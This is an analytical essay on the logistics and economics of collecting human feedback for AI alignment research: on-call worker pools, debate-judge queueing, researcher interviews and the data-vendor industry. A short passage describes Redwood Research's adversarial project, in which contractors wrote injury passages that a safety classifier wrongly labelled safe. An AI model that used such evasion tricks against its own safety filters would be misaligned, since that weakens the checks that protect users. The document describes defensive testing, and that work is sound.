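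Chorus advertised ten places for workers whenever a conversation began, and any places still open when it ended became 30-minute stints on call. Pay came to $28.90 a day, not counting bonuses. Users waited an average of 72 seconds for the first reply, and 88% of conversations got one within two minutes.

A later version advertised fewer places when people were already waiting. Huang and colleagues report that the average cost per conversation fell from $5.05 to $2.29, while the average wait for a first reply rose from 72 to 110 seconds. They also changed the pay rules, so comparing the two versions doesn't show exactly how much money the extra 38 seconds saved.

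*A 10-Month-Long Deployment Study of On-Demand Recruiting for Low-Latency Crowdsourcing* (Huang and Bigham, 2017) followed this version from July 2016 to April 2017. Workers were now paid $0.25 for about 33 minutes on call. When recalled, 80–90% of waiting workers responded within the promised 20 seconds, and the average response took 7.7 seconds. Response rates were lowest among workers who had waited 15–25 minutes. Huang and Bigham suggest that workers learned to pay attention again near the end, when they had to confirm their presence to be paid.

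People kept coming when called throughout the ten months. But about half of the advertisements went out when nobody was waiting in the pool, and how quickly workers arrived then depended on the marketplace. Advertising more places helped. With five places, the first worker arrived within two minutes only 40% of the time, but with eight, the first arrived within 80 seconds 79% of the time.

Chorus paid people to wait for conversations, but demand was low, and only about one in six waiting stints led to one. This was affordable at $0.25 a stint, but Chorus would have cost far more with experts paid $100 an hour.

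Workers accepted such low pay partly because they could earn money elsewhere at the same time. In a survey of 101 of them, 79% said they usually did other paid tasks while waiting. Their main complaint was still the low pay for waiting, ahead of having to respond quickly or commit half an hour.

The survey suggests that $71 per request is too high an estimate for a well-run pool of experts. Judges can label ordinary batches until a debate needs their attention, so they are productive for most of the hour. The cost of keeping them available would then be mainly the interruptions and a small on-call bonus. This requires a supply of batch work that suits the same experts and that they can drop within seconds without spoiling it.

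### Idle judges and idle processors

If training stops until a verdict arrives, the team also pays for idle processors. The six-judge pool costs $71 per request and cuts the wait from three hours to an average of about a minute, so it saves money if the idle processors cost more than about $24 an hour.

At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per processor, $24 rents eight processors for an hour. Prices vary with the chip and the contract, but the cost of waiting depends more on the size of the training run. At that price, a three-hour wait would waste about $9,000 on a run with 1,000 processors, so even a pool of judges much larger than needed would be cheap by comparison.

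In asynchronous training, though, the model keeps learning from the labels it already has and takes in new ones as they arrive. The 2017 robot and Atari experiments worked this way, whereas the 2019 language system paused when labels fell behind schedule. Haas and colleagues' labelling system, CLAMShell, also retrained its models continually in the background. It used the latest finished model to choose the next items to label, even if newer labels had since arrived. Haas and colleagues found that this didn't noticeably slow learning.

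Those experiments trained small classifiers to recognise handwritten digits and to tell birds from aeroplanes. Reinforcement learning can change a language model's outputs much more while a judge is thinking, so old labels might do more harm in RLHF.

Asynchronous training keeps processors from sitting idle, but it requires more debates to be in progress at once. Suppose training needs five verdicts an hour. If each debate takes 12 hours 40 minutes, the team must keep about 63 going at once. If each takes 44 minutes, four are enough. Both arrangements produce 120 verdicts a day, but the slower one's verdicts are on a model that is half a day older. The team must also either store that older model to finish its debates or let a newer one take over partway through.

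Labels that are half a day old are probably fine for training, given that Anthropic and Meta trained successful assistants on weekly batches. A team that wants verdicts only as training data therefore has little reason to pay for an on-call pool. The better reason to pay for one is to save researchers' time, because someone who wants to see how a new set of debate rules works before changing them can't make progress while waiting by running 62 other debates under the same rules.

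### Where the assumptions fail

Workers differ widely in speed, but Erlang's formula treats them as interchangeable. In the medical labelling that Haas and colleagues studied, the fastest worker averaged 28.5 seconds per task, while the median worker took 4 minutes. When workers ran out of new tasks, CLAMShell gave them copies of tasks that others hadn't finished and kept whichever answer came first. It also replaced people who were consistently slow. Together with its other techniques, these methods produced labels up to eight times faster and made the timing far more predictable.

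Giving a copy of a task to a second person works well when they can do it as quickly as the first. But a backup judge would have to read the whole debate, and might still be reading when the original judge returned. A pool of judges that rewards speed could also fill up with people who skim, so it needs separate checks on the quality of their judgements.

Requiring expertise also splits the pool. Suppose half of the five hourly requests need a biologist and half need a lawyer. Each group then needs four people to keep the chance of an empty pool under 5%, so the team needs eight judges instead of six, and idle pay rises from $71 to $111 per request. Splitting the pool has the opposite effect to sharing one between teams, and it limits how much a company could save by serving customers in different fields.

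Demand is also less steady than the formula requires. For given average rates, the distribution of recruitment times doesn't affect the result, but the distribution of requests does. Bernstein and colleagues state that neither distribution matters. A team that starts 20 debates together every four hours averages five requests an hour, like the team in the example. But six judges can take only six of those debates at once, so 70% have to wait, rather than the 2.8% the formula gives.

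A research team often decides when its debates start. It can spread them out, or book judges for an afternoon and give them one debate after another. On-call pools were designed for requests that nobody can schedule, such as a Chorus user's next message. A team that can schedule its debates may get most of the speed of an on-call pool while paying judges for much less idle time.

The assumption that each worker can start immediately causes the most trouble for debate. If a new judge takes over at each step, they first have to read what has happened so far. Five minutes of reading before each of the last three steps would lengthen the 44-minute debate to 59 minutes. In a long debate, the reading time would grow with every step.

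Chorus had this problem because workers came and went. It showed newcomers the earlier messages and a board where workers could record important facts. The board also needed moderating, because one worker filled it with 50 copies of the letter "a" and 30 of "d". Even with the shared history, workers gave inconsistent answers. When two users asked where the assistant was, workers told one that it was in the United Kingdom and the other that it was in Florida.

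Calling back the same judge avoids the rereading but requires that person to be available. At the recall rates Chorus achieved, a judge who left after each step would return all three times in only about 51–73% of debates. Over longer periods, many people can drop out. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that 50% of workers abandoned a study that invited them back several times to check claims about COVID-19.

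Keeping the same judge for the whole debate is simpler. The team then waits for a person only once, so the total time is w + d × t instead of d × (w + t). With a three-hour search for the judge, the four-step debate takes 3 hours 40 minutes, nine hours less than if the team waited for a judge at every step. The judge is idle only while the AI agents write.

Factored cognition can't use this shortcut as easily, because it is meant to divide a problem among people who each see only a small part. Because each part is small, though, a new worker has little to read, and almost anyone in the pool can take the next step. On-call pools therefore suit factored cognition better than debate, as long as the tasks are simple enough for people who can be hired cheaply by the minute.

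## What research teams say takes the time: interviews and first-hand accounts

An on-call pool of raters only helps once a task is ready to send out. Before that, someone has to write the instructions, build the web page that raters use, find people who can do the work, and read enough of their answers to know whether they understood the task. AI safety researchers who have run such projects say this work takes much of their time, but they disagree about how much of it others could do for them.

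### The 2022 inquiry

Handing this work to a specialist company was a popular idea in 2022. *High-quality human data*, a winning entry in a project ideas competition run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic grant-maker, proposed a startup that would put data quality ahead of cost, follow complex instructions and give researchers a fast feedback loop. Its tasks would include judging critiques of arguments and breaking hard questions into easier ones, which are the parts that people do in debate and amplification. According to the proposal, some alignment teams managed their own contractors because existing services didn't fully meet their needs, and a good startup could save their top researchers a lot of time. *Data collection for AI alignment*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, credits the alignment researcher Beth Barnes with suggesting such a company.

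L Rudolf L and Matt Putz, two recent graduates, considered founding an organization to provide human data for alignment research. *Why we're not founding a human-data-for-alignment org* describes their interviews with about 15 alignment researchers, most of whom they chose because the researchers' work needed human data. To avoid polite encouragement, they first asked what was slowing the researchers down, without mentioning data. They then asked about past projects and how long the work had taken, and spent less time on what the researchers might want in future.

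Many of the researchers lost significant time to data collection, but no lab described it as a key bottleneck that it would go to great lengths to fix. When asked what most held back their progress, many researchers named a shortage of talented people, especially those good at machine learning.

One researcher sounded like an ideal customer and said their team would pay about three times its current rate for much better feedback. But that researcher hadn't yet used Surge AI, a data company that other interviewees mostly liked. L Rudolf L and Putz dropped the plan, and the Future Fund took the idea off its list in response.

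Their questions were good for testing a business idea but less useful for finding out what faster pipelines would make possible, because nobody has past experience of an experiment they never ran. The researcher who would have paid triple also said that their team skipped many projects because it couldn't get good enough feedback. A lab might feel no urgent need for interactive feedback because it has already planned its research around not having it.

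The sample is also small, and the times are recalled rather than measured. The interviewees' opinions weren't fully independent either. L Rudolf L and Putz found that researchers often knew from conversation about other teams' experiences with Surge, so some of the praise for it may come from the same few experiences.

### WebGPT's 60%

WebGPT was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the web. One person at OpenAI estimated that about 60% of the team's effort went into some form of data collection, the largest figure from the interviews. Giving more weight to the most talented people's time didn't change the estimate much, so the work didn't fall mainly to junior researchers.

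*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton, Balaji and colleagues, 2021) reports measured times for the raters' work. Raters produced 6,209 demonstrations of answering a question by browsing the web, at about 15 minutes each, and made 21,548 comparisons between pairs of answers, at about 10 minutes each. Together these took roughly 5,100 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work for one person.

Five of the 56 raters provided about half the data. If their share of the hours was similar, each worked about 510 hours, while the other 51 averaged about 50. Losing one of the five would have reduced the data by about a tenth. This fits with OpenAI staff telling L Rudolf L and Putz that it was hard to get highly competent raters for consistent hours.

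The 60% refers to OpenAI's own staff, and it can't be checked because the paper doesn't report their hours. It is plausible, though, because the four people who led the project also ran all the data collection, wrote the code, ran the experiments and wrote the paper. They prepared a video and detailed instructions, gave candidates a paid trial lasting a few hours, and checked the results by hand. They also completed around 100 comparisons to see whether raters agreed with them, which would take about 17 hours at the raters' average speed.

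Some of the effort went into questions whose answers the team didn't end up using in training. The full comparison procedure asked raters to judge how trustworthy the sources were, mark how well the evidence supported each claim, and rate the answers on several scales before giving an overall verdict, which was the only part used to train the model. Nakano and colleagues tried using some of the other answers too, but the reward model didn't get significantly better. The extra steps may still have helped raters reach a sound verdict, and the team had to collect the answers to learn that they added little.

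OpenAI used Surge mostly to find raters, and built the interfaces and managed the project itself. At least one person at OpenAI wanted a service that would take over hiring, firing, interfaces and quality checks. Edwin Chen of Surge replied in a comment on the inquiry that Surge already wrote instructions, built interfaces and ran quality controls for customers, and probably needed to explain this better. So some of the 60% may have been work that OpenAI could have bought.

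One OpenAI researcher said that communicating an idea reliably was often more work than doing the job themselves. The team also felt that improving quality further took a lot of its own time, and that money alone couldn't buy those improvements.

### Redwood's contractors

Redwood Research, a non-profit alignment lab, also used Surge. It wanted a classifier that could stop a story-writing model from describing injuries. Contractors tried to write passages in which someone got hurt but which the classifier would label safe, and Redwood then trained the classifier on the passages it had mislabeled.

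Redwood was happy with Surge overall. New data came back slowly at first, but one interviewee called the pace by the end "pretty good". Redwood staff still found working with human feedback somewhat painful. They told L Rudolf L and Putz that this was mostly because people are slower and messier than code, not because Surge did a bad job.

Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, published that September, puts more of the blame on the project's plan. The team updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the final version of their tools. Many contractors found a simple trick that worked and kept using it. If Redwood had collected many small batches and retrained the classifier after each, the old tricks might have stopped working and contractors would have had to find new ones.

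Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, was also the first author of the 2019 OpenAI study that recommended batches. The two lessons are compatible, because Redwood complained about having too few rounds and didn't call for continuous labeling. But if each round takes a week to arrange, a team will be tempted to run only one or two.

Redwood's instructions to contractors also caused problems. It told them to write passages that got the lowest possible injury score from the classifier while still involving an injury, so they mostly wrote borderline cases. In one typical example, a character only hints that someone else's throat was slit the day before. The classifier was therefore trained on few blatant injuries, and after the project a researcher found a blatant one that it classified as safe. Redwood says it can't blame the contractors, who did what it asked.

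Ziegler told Filan (2022), in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that the team had accidentally sorted its fan fiction alphabetically before taking the first part of it. The story-writing model therefore learned largely from stories about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. By the time the team considered fixing this, all its data consisted of labels on that model's writing, so it left the mistake in place. A programmer can usually fix a bug early in a pipeline and rerun everything overnight, but redoing human labels means paying people to repeat months of work.

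Another mistake took less work to fix. Redwood had collected two labels on each of 100,000 test examples before it realised that it was measuring the wrong thing. It had estimated how often the classifier missed an injury in randomly chosen text. It needed to know how often an injury got through when the story model kept generating text until the classifier accepted something, which gives the classifier more chances to make a mistake. Labelling fresh outputs for all four versions of the classifier would have taken four times as many labels, so the team worked out a way to reweight the labels it already had.

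For its next experiments, Redwood chose simpler tasks that a program could check, because the program gave feedback much faster than contractors could. This is strong evidence that the delays mattered, since a team rarely gives up a realistic task to save a little time. Redwood solved the problem by removing the people, but researchers studying how people judge debates can't do that.

### What the teams blamed

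L Rudolf L and Putz agreed with Redwood's interviewees. They concluded that collecting human data is slow largely because dealing with people is messy, and that existing companies weren't doing a bad job. That answers their question of whether a new company could do much better than Surge, but it doesn't show that the delays are unavoidable. Redwood's infrequent updates and misleading instructions were its own choices, and a more experienced team might have avoided both.

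People at OpenAI thought organisational barriers and poor communication mattered more than a lack of technical knowledge. They also wished that someone at Surge had understood their project better, and some thought that raters' work would have been easier to check if Surge had more people with machine-learning experience.

Other interviewees were short of web developers. Many projects need a custom interface, and the job often went to a junior machine-learning researcher who could, with effort, put together some kind of website. The next junior researcher often knew or preferred different frameworks and libraries. Teams could hire a freelancer, but one researcher wanted the same person for a year or two, so that the team would know that person's work and keep the same technology. L Rudolf L and Putz concluded that a typical project needs skills in interface design, operations, machine learning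 and data science, which usually means at least three people.

The researcher who would have paid triple gave the most hopeful estimate. They had recently spent a month writing quality-check examples, screening raters and adjusting instructions. They guessed that an outside organisation might cut this to as little as a day, but had never used such a service.

It also conflicts with how many of the other interviewees described writing instructions. A team writes a draft, sees what raters produce, finds that they have misread something or that the question was bad, and writes another draft. Better raters and more experienced writers would need fewer rounds. But researchers regarded the rounds as a key part of the research, because they find out what they want to ask by going through them.

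If a set of instructions needs five revisions and each test batch takes a day to come back, the team needs at least a week, no matter who writes the instructions. If raters on call return a small test batch within half an hour, the team could finish all five rounds in an afternoon. Fast feedback helps most while the task is still changing, as it is when a team is trying out new debate rules.

### What software, money and neither could remove

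The interviewees didn't sort their complaints by remedy, so the middle column of this table is a judgement based on their accounts.

| Reported delay | What could remove it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Junior researchers build a new website for each project | Software: a shared interface that teams can adapt | Changes for each new experiment |
| Contractors repeat the same tricks because the model rarely changes | Software: automatic retraining after each small batch | Checking the labels before each update |
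| Researchers screen raters and check trial work by hand | Money: a vendor or an operations specialist | Deciding what counts as a good answer |
| Skilled raters don't offer steady hours | Money: better pay and regular jobs | Gaps between projects |
| Software engineers cost too much to rate code | Money: a much larger budget | The same high cost next time |
| The vendor doesn't understand the project | Money, in part: a data specialist who works inside the team | Explaining ideas that are still changing |
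| Researchers rewrite the task after reading the answers | Neither: this is part of the research | Faster test batches would shorten each round |
| An early mistake affects all later labels | Neither, once the labels exist | A small first batch would limit the loss |

Money is the least certain remedy. Most raters are contractors without benefits or job security, and L Rudolf L and Putz suggest that better jobs would attract more talented people. But they expect permanent jobs to be hard to offer, because demand rises and falls and different projects need different people. Small organisations would find this especially difficult.

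The 60% estimate gives a rough limit on what any remedy could achieve. If a perfect service took over all data collection, a team like WebGPT's would need only 40% of its former effort per project and could do two and a half times as many projects. If half of the data work was really rewriting the task, the service could take over only the other half, which would save the team 30% of its effort and let it do about 1.4 times as many projects. That would still be a large gain, but nobody has published the actual split between rewriting the task and the rest of the data work.

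Smaller teams have less work to outsource. Ought spent about 15 hours a week gathering data and would have been happy to outsource it. That's well under half a full-time job, so twenty customers like Ought would support a company of seven or eight people. L Rudolf L and Putz reached a similar figure by different reasoning, guessing that they would have about ten staff after five years if things went unusually well.

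### Interactive work needs more from people and changes more often

WebGPT's raters each worked alone, even when they spent 15 minutes browsing, and Redwood's contractors played against software. Neither project required one person to wait for another's answer, so their reports show how much preparation human data takes but don't measure the delay that waiting adds in amplification or a debate between people. 80,000 Hours mentions this problem in its list of a data specialist's tasks, which includes scheduling contractors so that work passed from one to the next finishes reasonably quickly.

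Interactive methods also need more reliable raters. In a comment on the inquiry, Barnes argued that amplification and similar schemes won't work unless people reliably read and follow the instructions. She hoped that data quality would get good enough for researchers to easily try complex interactions, such as asking people to use a tool that searches for a model's mistakes. A careless rater spoils only some of the labels in a batch, and the team can throw those out, but a careless answer near the bottom of an amplification tree can mislead everyone above it.

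Ought had a different reason for not building a large pipeline early on. It wanted good feedback on its experimental set-up, so it ran small experiments with people who already understood amplification and its purpose. It worried that a bigger operation would produce busywork without helping to answer the question it cared about.

Ought's experiments changed a lot from week to week. At first participants broke a task into parts, but later they broke down the evaluation of an answer instead. Ought thought it would have been a mistake to scale up at any point until then instead of continuing to refine the set-up. Software built for the first version might have needed rebuilding for the second, and hundreds of newly trained raters would have had to learn a different job. Ought still expected to need larger experiments eventually, and planned to move from volunteers to contractors.

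Ought's experience is evidence against building one polished system for amplification before anyone knows which version works. Researchers at that stage need tools they can change in a day and a few capable people who don't mind repeated rule changes. Vendors that make their money from large, stable orders have less reason to provide them.

### Staffing since 2022

Large developers have since hired people for some of this work. In 2022 OpenAI had at least one in-house specialist in human data and was advertising for more, and Anthropic was recruiting its own team. An undated OpenAI advertisement, *Software Engineer, Research Human Data*, which was on a job board in May 2026, describes an engineering team for human data. Its engineers build prototypes, tools and platforms with researchers, and take feedback methods from early experiments to production. WebGPT's four lead authors had to do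 much of this themselves, though the advertisement doesn't show how much time the team saves.

The complaint about web developers is probably the most outdated. A coding agent such as Cursor's Composer can now write much of a simple rating page, which leaves a junior researcher with less to do, though it can't tell the researcher whether the question in the instructions is the right one.

Shallow Review's *Data quality for alignment*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of only 20 to 50 full-time staff work on data quality. A non-profit that wants to test a new debate protocol can't use tools that OpenAI keeps internal, and L Rudolf L and Putz expected small labs to keep depending on outside providers.

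## What the data vendors sell, and why live feedback is a small product

The outside providers that small labs depend on have grown very large since 2022. One of them, Mercor, hires professionals to produce material for training and testing AI models. Investors valued it at $20 billion in November 2026, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, claimed in a post that it had gross sales of $250 million in the latest month and more than 100 customers, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*.

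The vendors mostly describe selling work that people finish before a model trains on it. The table gives a rough idea of the market's size. The figures for Micro1 and Handshake come from Inc. Russia, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, and those for Snorkel AI come from CNA's *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*. Annualised revenue projects recent sales over a whole year, so a fast-growing company may not yet have earned that much in a year.

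| Company | Size | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $3 billion annualised gross revenue, November 2026 | Company claim |
| Handshake | Over $1 billion annualised gross revenue, earlier in 2026 | TechCrunch |
| Micro1 | $500 million annualised gross revenue, August 2026 | One unnamed source, via TechCrunch |
| Snorkel AI | Over $350 million annualised revenue, September 2026 | Company claim |
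| Scale AI | Valued at about $29 billion, June 2025 | Meta's purchase of a 49% stake |
| Surge AI | Valued at about $24 billion | Forbes estimate |

Gross revenue includes what vendors pass on to their workers. Micro1's net revenue is $150–200 million, or 30–40% of gross. Inc. Russia also says that Micro1 keeps 60–70%. That contradicts the net figure, so 60–70% is probably the workers' share.

Mercor's numbers suggest a similar split. The company says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $1.5 billion a year, compared with annualised gross revenue of roughly $2 billion at the time. The average contractor would earn about $930 a week, or 21 hours' pay at $45 an hour. Scale claims over 700,000 graduates, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), the Chinese version of Josh Dzieza's feature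 for The Verge. But that number seems to cover everyone registered with Scale, while Mercor's covers people who are currently working.

### Managed projects, panels and live crowds

Managed vendors such as Surge, Scale, Mercor, Turing and Invisible recruit the workers, supervise them and deliver the results. Self-service panels such as Mechanical Turk and Prolific give customers access to workers, but the customers write the instructions and run the study themselves. The largest developers also have in-house teams, like OpenAI's human-data engineers.

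Developers could request work from people through software before most of these companies began their current business. In 2019 Scale returned labels fast enough to feed OpenAI's live training runs. The Chorus chat assistant hired people through Mechanical Turk whenever a user started a conversation. Rapidata, which reportedly collects ratings while models train, sells something similar today.

Scale's and Rapidata's services return separate judgements, though. Chorus chained people's work together, but its researchers had to write their own software to do it. Keeping one judge on a debate from start to finish is a different service, and a team that wants it would probably have to order it specially.

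Managed vendors sell RLHF in rounds. Digital Divide Data describes a service that designs prompts and rubrics, gets raters to apply them consistently, and then collects preferences round by round. It says the best providers connect raters' output directly to reward model training and flag changes as the model improves. That would help with the stale labels batches produce, but the customer still gets feedback between rounds rather than during them.

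Arena, whose public website lets visitors compare two models' answers, is the clearest recent sign that people will pay for quick human comparisons. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his 2026 course on RLHF that Arena reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within roughly eight months of launching a testing service for businesses. That is substantial, but only about a thirtieth of Mercor's claimed gross revenue. Debate judges also have to stay longer than Arena's visitors, who can leave as soon as they pick the better of two answers.

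### From contract to usable data

A research team first has to persuade a vendor to take its order. Lambert says that access depends on relationships, and that vendors have limited supply and favour big budgets and well-known brands. He says a typical contract with several deliveries costs about $500,000.

Vendors must have enough willing workers overall. Mercor claims to accept only 1–2% of its talent pool, according to bianet, a Turkish news site, and workers on several projects describe many people competing for the same few tasks. The shortage may be of people with particular expertise, or of managers who can set up a new kind of project. Either shortage would put a small customer with an unusual request at a disadvantage.

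After signing a contract, the buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions for every task. Recruitment can then be very fast if the vendor already has people registered. Katya, a writer whom Dzieza interviewed, waited weeks for her first Mercor job after an interview with an AI system. Her second offer arrived on a Sunday evening, and the introductory video call was 45 minutes after she signed.

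The first deliveries often disappoint the buyer. Lambert describes an early period in which the buyer narrows its goals and methods and throws out much of the first batches. Suppose a contract pays for five equal batches and the buyer discards half of each of the first two. A fifth of the data is wasted, so each usable label costs 25% more than the contract price per label.

Sama's *RLHF TRAINING DATA FOR LLM ALIGNMENT* advertises a 99% first-batch acceptance rate. That figure and Lambert's account could both be true, because a customer may accept labels that follow the instructions perfectly, then train on them and discover that the instructions specified the wrong thing. A vendor can't prevent that by checking its raters more carefully.

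The buyer also needs a way to use the labels. According to Lambert, even simple preference data requires an existing, reliable training process, and few teams have enough time to use human data fully. He says buyers spend millions and waste part of it. A safety group that wants to study judges rather than train a model avoids this problem but must still get through the poor early batches.

### What these terms mean for a small research team

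Lambert doesn't give a minimum order, but a debate experiment can be tiny compared with the typical contract he describes. In the earlier example, the judge spends a total of 40 minutes on each debate, so judges for 200 debates would cost about $13,000 at $100 an hour, less than 3% of $500,000. A vendor might need nearly as much effort to set up this project as a large one, because somebody still has to find suitable judges and explain an unfamiliar task.

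A self-service panel suits that budget better and lets the researchers change the instructions at any time. But they then have to screen the judges, check their work and build the interface, which are some of the jobs that took so much of the WebGPT team's time.

Confidentiality is another problem. Workers often know the customer only as "the client". Under one Mercor agreement, they can say little more than that they provide expertise in some field to help a leading AI lab. Workers are so worried about breaking these rules that they invent a second code name on public forums for projects that already have one.

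A large developer has good reason to hide what it is training its next model to do, but that secrecy doesn't suit research on judging. Ought wanted participants who understood amplification and why it mattered. A team studying debate may also want judges to discuss afterwards which arguments misled them, and other researchers will want to know who the judges were and what they were told.

Contracts often restrict what the customer can publish too. Lambert says that very few developers have released human preference data along with the methods they used to collect it, and he considers NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets the best examples. His former team at Hugging Face was able to publish No Robots, a set of human-written examples it had bought. A safety group that wants to publish its debates should negotiate the right to do so before signing, while it can still choose another vendor.

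### From comparisons to rubrics and task environments

Comparisons are no longer the main product of many experts' work. According to 凤凰网, developers worried that models trained on people's ratings were getting better at sounding clever than at doing useful work. Programming was an exception because software could check whether code worked by running it. Nobody had an equivalent test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers began paying experts to write such tests.

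An expert might start with a request the current model fails to handle, which workers call a stumper. The expert then writes a rubric and an ideal answer that satisfies it. Some customers also want the expert to explain each step towards that answer in the style of a chatbot thinking aloud. Other people check the rubric or use it to grade answers.

In a larger product, which Mercor calls world-building, a team role-plays a workplace. Lawyers, consultants or bankers get email accounts, calendars and a chat application, and produce a hundred or more files about an invented business, such as a mining company deciding whether to build data centres. One worker recalled spending 16 hours a day on such files for several days. A second team then gives a model work to do inside the invented company, looks for tasks the model fails, and writes the rubrics and ideal answers.

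The result is a task environment, a simulated setting in which a model can act and receive a score. Developers can run it whenever and as often as they like without involving the consultants again.

These projects do have steps that depend on each other. Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida, says in El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más "escuchado" por Milei* that her Mercor team of 40 writes instructions for AI systems based on fictional cases. A second team reviews the AI's answers, and a third adds further information. Hundreds of people work on the project.

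The teams avoid waiting for one another by keeping a supply of unfinished cases. Kozak can write another request while someone reviews her last one. In amplification, a supply of other people's questions would also keep everyone busy, but each original problem would take just as long.

### Why a rubric can be reused

A comparison only covers two particular outputs, so new outputs need fresh labels. Manning's edition of Lambert's book lists this as one of two main challenges with preference data. An expert writes a rubric for a question, so a model judge can apply it to answers generated later.

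Suppose an expert spends eight hours writing a rubric at $45 an hour, which costs $360. If a model judge uses the rubric to grade 800 answers during training, the expert's work costs 45 cents per answer, and running the judge adds a computing cost. If people instead spent 10 minutes judging each answer, the work would take 133 hours and cost $6,000 at the same rate. Using the rubric may be worse if the model judge misapplies it, but the price difference would pay for a lot of checking.

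Vendors gain even more when they can sell the same material repeatedly. If a vendor sells that rubric once for $600, it keeps 40% of the revenue after paying the expert. If four customers each buy it at that price, the vendor keeps 85%. Inc. Russia reports that Micro1 has a gross margin of 80–90% on its ready-made data, some of which it can sell to several customers.

Snorkel, which initially sold software, has gone further in this direction. It now sells finished datasets and task environments, and its chief executive, Alex Ratner, told Reuters that it charges for these products rather than for people's labour. Experts design the tasks and rubrics, and AI does much of the checking. Snorkel says its annualised revenue rose from roughly $20 million to over $350 million in the year after it launched this business.

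A vendor can sell a live judgement only once. If a judge interrupts a debate to ask Alice whether an expedited passport would arrive in time, the question is useful only in that debate, and the vendor has to find the judge again for the next one. The vendor could still charge a high price per hour, but its revenue would grow only as fast as the number of hours worked.

Rubrics lose value too, because some developers want them only for tasks that their models can't yet do. A rubric may become useless as soon as a model learns the task. Its fixed criteria can also miss a mistake that its writers didn't anticipate, but that a debater could still point out.

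Safety researchers could still buy much of what they need in advance. An invented company with a hundred files resembles the long design document in the amplification example. Experts could write questions about the company months before any debates, along with answers they know to be right or wrong. The researchers would then need people to take part live only for the decisions they want to study.

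### Keeping trained judges available

A debate judge who has practised and learned the rules is valuable only if they return for later experiments. Recent accounts from workers suggest that vendors often lose such people or send them away.

Katya's first Mercor project, writing rubrics and ideal answers, stopped two days after she started. A few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. In an account excerpted in Longreads (2026), Fowler, a screenwriter, says that platforms hired and fired her on seven projects between February and April 2026. The work interface or the Slack channel would vanish without explanation. Mercor told her in reply that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible" when projects change (Longreads, 2026).

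Longer projects can end just as harshly. Deniz, a consultant for the Russian company Yandex, told bianet that he and about 30 colleagues learned by email that their two-year project was over.

Suppose a judge needs ten hours of paid practice before their verdicts are useful. Practice adds 2.5% to the cost of their time if they then judge for 400 hours, but 25% if the project ends after 40, and the next project has to train someone new. The loss is worse if the project relied on a few especially productive people, as WebGPT did.

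Some of these accounts describe something close to an on-call pool. In Katya's second project, managers announced that tasks would arrive in half an hour, and people dropped whatever they were doing to get one. Victoria, a communications specialist who spoke to bianet, says her project tripled its workforce and tasks disappeared within seconds. Her billed hours fell from 20 a week to three in total over her last two weeks, while she spent many unpaid hours refreshing the page.

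So vendors can get professionals to start within seconds, and a shortage of people who respond quickly isn't always what delays live feedback. But these workers weren't paid to wait, whereas the on-call pools in earlier research paid people at least a little for it. Unpaid waiting also carries legal risk. In April 2026 Scale agreed to a $12.5 million settlement over claims that included unpaid queue time and misclassifying contractors. A vendor that wants to sell reliable access to judges should expect to pay them for waiting and pass the cost on.

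Shorter deadlines can also lead workers to underreport their time. A retail specialist writing stumpers for Mercor had eight hours for each task at first, then five, then three and a half. Katya's third project gave her harder work with the same time limit and paid $8 an hour less. Chris, a television writer, switched off the company's time-tracking software while he read instructions so that he would appear faster. If a task overran, he finished it unpaid.

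This could mislead a research team as well as hurt the workers. A team might use the vendor's recorded times to estimate how long it takes to judge a debate carefully. If judges hide their reading time, the estimate will be too low, and the team may set a deadline that other judges can meet only by skimming or by asking a chatbot.

These stories come from people who agreed to speak to journalists, so they probably overrepresent bad experiences. Kozak earns as much from 20 hours a week with Mercor as from 40 hours as a social worker. The Yandex team lasted two years, even though Yandex paid experts much less than vendors such as Mercor. bianet credits Yandex with more stable work and good team leaders. The Yandex case is useful to a small research group because it suggests that some skilled people will accept less money for steady work with managers who answer their questions.

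### Monitoring and the Mercor breach

In April 2026 workers filed several federal class-action lawsuits against Mercor after a major security breach involving a third party. According to bianet, the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of workers' computers.

Mercor had this information because of how it hires and supervises people. Applicants speak to an AI interviewer on camera. Once hired, they install software called Insightful, which monitors their computer activity and records working time to the second. Vendors say they need such software to measure hours and catch workers who use AI. In a live debate, it could also confirm that the judge was reading.

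But each screenshot of a judge's screen may also show the customer's work, such as an unreleased model's answers or material for testing whether a model gives dangerous advice. A customer can reduce this risk by hosting the debate on its own system and forbidding screenshots, but it would then need another way to check attendance. The safest experiments for a small team to outsource use public models and harmless questions, because a leak would reveal little about the research. The vendor would still have the workers' faces and interviews on file.

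### The case for a specialist supplier

The 2022 commenter's proposal and the human-data company that L Rudolf L and Putz decided not to found rest on the same four claims: researchers want live feedback, they would pay someone else to provide it, tools built for one project would help with the next, and existing vendors won't do the job.

Demand for human data is clear, but there is less evidence of demand for people inside a running process. Arena and Rapidata have customers for quick comparisons. The most concrete figure for demand among safety researchers is still Ought's 15 hours of data gathering a week. Twenty groups each using that many hours, and paying $100 an hour, would spend about $1.6 million a year, which Mercor claims to sell in about four and a half hours.

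Easier access might increase demand, since at least one team in the 2022 interviews had skipped projects because it lacked good feedback. But even if spending rose fivefold, it would support only a small company by this industry's standards, and much of the money would go to judges.

Customers would outsource some of the work. Developers already spend billions on outside experts, even though they have their own data teams. A safety group would gladly hand over recruitment, payment and scheduling, but it would be less willing to hand over the instructions, since rewriting them is part of the research. A supplier would therefore need staff who work alongside the researchers, and keeping them on between experiments is expensive.

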